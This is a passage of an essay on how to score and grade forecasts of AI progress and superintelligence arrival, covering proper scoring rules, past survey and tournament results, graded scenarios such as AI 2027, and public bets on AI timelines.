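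*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term on the right depends on what she reports, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. The colleague believes 40%, so she expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 40% and 0.33 if she reports 70% to sound bold. Statisticians call a rule proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting what they believe. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, she would expect 0.48 for reporting 40% but only 0.40 for reporting 0%, so she would have an incentive to report false certainty.

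The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so for an event that happened, 70% scores 0.36 and 40% scores 0.92. It punishes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If one sceptic gave 5% to an event that happened and another gave 1%, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.90 and 0.98), but their logarithmic scores are 3.0 and 4.6. Somebody who gave 0% gets an infinite penalty. The difference between two people's logarithmic scores depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so the factor of sixteen by which a sceptic might beat Dario Amodei is equivalent to a difference of 2.8 in their logarithmic scores.

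A forecast needs a probability before it can be scored. Someone who says "ASI could arrive by 2028" might mean 5% or 50%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the Brier score is 0.0025 for a 5% forecast and 0.25 for a 50% forecast, so anyone who assigns the probability afterwards determines the score.

### Scoring a date

For a whole arrival distribution, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

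CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *A*(*t*))² d*t*,

where *F*(*t*) is the chance the forecaster gave to arrival by time *t*, and *A*(*t*) is 0 before the event arrives and 1 afterwards. This amounts to asking "Has it arrived yet?" at every moment and adding up the Brier scores. The result is in years. For somebody who named one date with certainty, it is simply the number of years by which they missed.

A forecaster who gave some probability to "never" would receive a penalty every year after ASI arrived, so the scoring needs a final date. The table adds up the year-end Brier scores from 2027 to 2040, using the colleague's latest curve, which gives a 40% chance of ASI by the end of 2031.

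| Forecast | ASI arrives in 2028 | ASI arrives in 2035 | No ASI by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 2028 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| The colleague's curve | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Certain of no ASI by the end of 2040 | 13 | 6 | 0 |

A forecaster who spreads her probability over many years avoids a terrible score but can't get a very good one. If ASI arrives in 2028, someone who was certain of that year will score much better than she does, even if he chose it at random. Skill can therefore be distinguished from luck only over a long run of forecasts.

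The colleague's forecast can first be scored at the end of 2027. If there is no ASI by then, her 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01 and a sceptic's 1% will get 0.0001, which hardly distinguishes them. The difference will be larger for a member of the AI Futures Project who gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 50% chance before 2028. That member will score 0.25 whether or not it arrives, while a sceptic who gave it 1% will score 0.98 if it does and 0.0001 if it doesn't.

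Some tournaments score forecasts before the outcome is known. For its long-run questions, the 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to make an effort now, but it doesn't penalize a mistake that everybody shares.

One test of calibration works before the outcome is known. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) describes asking readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer, including one for how AI would place in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be in 2027.

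### Forecasts made in 2022

The 2022 tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI's results on tests, and the table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
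|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On a typical row, the experts gave about 2.8 times as much probability to the actual outcome. Multiplying the four ratios together gives 65, but this overstates the experts' advantage because the same surge in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

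Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, so their forecasts of slow AI progress didn't come from a general habit of doubting new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. This only mildly supports relying on measured trends such as METR's, because the simple rules did well partly on slow-moving quantities and on unlikely events that didn't happen, and ASI would be neither.

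The tournament has one question close to the colleague's, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the AI experts at 9%, although only five of the experts answered.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most with some experience in the field, predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

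| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
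| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their largest errors were outside the benchmarks. Compared with their forecasts, AI companies earned almost twice as much and the public was about a third as worried.

Most of the errors over the following months were underestimates of AI progress. In the 18 months that Todd reviewed, superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, followed by AI researchers. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

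Todd also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had already reached 94% by September 2026. For three of his five formal forecasts, the result fell within his range, and the other two results came much sooner. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. This was reasonable at the time, but it meant that his forecasts would be wrong if either trend continued.

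### The mathematics milestone

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that they can, and it passed the checking program Lean. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.

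Other forecasters were closer, but still not close. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

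A miss of 28 years is less bad than it sounds. Someone who expects an event in 2054 because they give it the same small chance every year must put that chance at about 2.3%, which adds up to 4% by September 2026. The typical researcher saw something happen that such a person would have given a 1-in-25 chance, which is a bad score but doesn't prove incompetence.

Subtracting 28 years doesn't correct the researchers' other dates either. The same survey's 50% date for HLMI was 2042, as Portfolio reported, so the subtraction would put HLMI in 2014. Oddly, the researchers expected machines to do every task better than human workers 12 years before they expected machines to solve a famous mathematics problem. The two dates are just about compatible, since human mathematicians hadn't solved the problem either, but many respondents probably never compared them.

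Researchers' earlier record was better. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers put dates on 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed those forecasts and judged the overall picture "just right". Researchers as a group predicted dates that were too late in a period when progress sped up, but they haven't always done so.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) grades the project's own scenario by its pace, where 100% means events are on schedule and 50% means they are taking twice as long. It put the pace of the measurable predictions at about 65%. The best model's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion.

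The result depends on how the graders average the predictions. Averaging by category put progress at 58–66% of the forecast pace, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. The result also depends on which version of the forecast they compare against. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

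By August 2026 the group's estimate had risen to 70–90%, but the group had dropped its older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so the two estimates don't cover the same set. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its prediction that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 was too low, as Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

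In the scenario, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 58% of the scenario's pace it would take 57 months and arrive in December 2029, and at 84% it would take 39 months and arrive in July 2028. The choice of average therefore moves the date by almost a year and a half. In February the group also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and estimated a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

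All these dates assume that the rest of the scenario will happen as written, only later. But the graded predictions come from the part before AI takes over the research. Even if a company matched the scenario's revenue for two years, we still wouldn't know whether automated researchers would reach superintelligence in a year.

### Company leaders

Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, but some of their forecasts have missed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit and four misses among five forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five forecasts are very few, and the ledger names no author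 and relies on AI models to check its verdicts.

A forecast can miss its deadline and still be only slightly wrong. If Arvind Narayanan is right about how much code AI now writes for many software teams, Amodei's forecast was early by only about a year. Musk's forecast was a more serious failure, because he predicted something close to superintelligence and nothing like it has appeared.

Any tally of expired ASI forecasts favours late forecasters until ASI arrives. Before then, only people who expected it early can have been proved wrong. Someone who expects ASI in 2060 can't be proved wrong before that year unless it arrives sooner. If it does, many late forecasts may be proved wrong at the same time.

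A tally of hits is also hard to judge if the forecasts came without probabilities, because a good score depends on how likely the predictions were to come true. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, which would be an excellent record for long shots but a poor one for near-certainties.

### From near predictions to ASI dates

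The evidence so far suggests that people who forecast benchmarks well don't share a distinctive view of when ASI will arrive, so the colleague probably can't choose a date by following them. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate about 2025. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risks.

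Epoch AI says two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. It considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland's early dates and Ege Erdil's late ones, so a new benchmark record can't settle their argument.

In 2025, AI passed the baseline set by human experts on RE-Bench (a score of 1), yet AI companies still needed researchers. RE-Bench's problems, like METR's other tasks, are tidier than real work. Broader economic effects have lagged too. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Revenue is the exception, which suggests that customers find AI more useful than sceptics thought.

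People who grade forecasts also choose which predictions to grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) checks a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade. Another grader could have picked different predictions, and "on track" is itself a forecast. The scorecard lists in advance the evidence that would change each verdict.

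Forecasters can also overcorrect. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra wrote that in earlier years she felt she had underestimated benchmarks and overestimated AI's usefulness. For 2025 she overestimated benchmarks and underestimated usefulness. Superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did in 2022, but now expect faster progress. In spring 2026 their median date for AI that completes eight-hour tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his dates later throughout 2025, but Mother Jones quotes him as saying this autumn that the intelligence explosion seems to be coming in 2027 "after all". Each change may have been right given the evidence, but a forecaster who has just been embarrassed by a forecast that was too slow has reason to suspect that her next one overcorrects.

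Most experts have underestimated the speed of progress, which might justify giving LEAP's panel less weight. The colleague calculates how her own forecast would change if she gave the panel half the weight of each of her other two outside forecasts. The pool would rise from 38% to 45% using the arithmetic mean, or from 31% to 41% using the geometric mean of odds. She had moved her forecast about halfway towards the pool, so it would rise by three to five points. She leaves it at 40% because she already accounted for the fast progress when she used METR's trend, and because nothing shows that people who forecast test scores accurately also forecast ASI accurately.

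### Public bets

A bet at least gives forecasters a financial reason to be specific. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, with ten agreed tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. The bet is much weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, since his side makes sense for anyone who puts AI's chance below 91%.

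The bet is still open. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but only 54 people had taken part, and most of the progress described above came later.

Another bet, described in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, is almost over. Remmelt agreed to pay Marcus (not Gary Marcus) $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026 and to receive $25,000 if there was, so he would break even if the chance of a crash were one in six. A crash requires two of three things: OpenAI earning under $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026, Anthropic earning under $400 million in either year, or Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion. The AI companies are earning tens of billions, so Remmelt has almost lost. In a comment on the post, he had already cut his estimate of his chances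 to one in eight, so he no longer thought the bet was a good one.

Betting odds don't always reflect what bettors believe. A reader of the economist Arnold Kling pointed out that a bettor who owns shares already gains from an AI boom. Such a bettor might sensibly bet against the boom as insurance, even while expecting it.

Bets on the economy also depend on how quickly AI changes it, not only on how capable AI becomes. The writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet that life would stay fairly normal until February 2029, and he could win even if AGI arrived in 2028. *zeshen's Shortform* lists his terms, which include US unemployment of no more than 18% and GDP no more than 35% above its February 2026 level. Scott Alexander would take the bet only for 2036, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. He expects AGI in the early 2030s and thinks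 such large effects might take a few more years.

The winner of a bet on ASI itself may have no use for the money, as with the colleague's imagined bets. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a wager that pays Karnofsky $5,000 if the economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. He will hardly notice $5,000 if the change is for the better, and there may be little to buy if it is for the worse.

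The believer can solve this by taking the money first. Suppose a sceptic pays her $1,000 today, and she repays a larger sum at the end of 2031 only if ASI hasn't arrived. At 4% interest, $1,000 would grow to $1,217 by then. The bet has no exception for a deliberate slowdown, so she uses her 33% chance of ASI by then, not the 40% that assumes nobody slows development. She therefore has a 67% chance of having to repay, and breaks even if the repayment is $1,217 / 0.67, or about $1,816. If the sceptic gives ASI a 5% chance, he breaks even at $1,281. If they agree on $1,500, they reveal that she puts the chance above 19% and he puts it below.

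Even this is an imperfect test. If ASI doesn't arrive, she will have borrowed $1,000 at about 8.4% a year, and someone short of cash might accept that rate without believing in superintelligence. The sceptic also has to trust her to repay him after five years in which she may have seen little point in saving.
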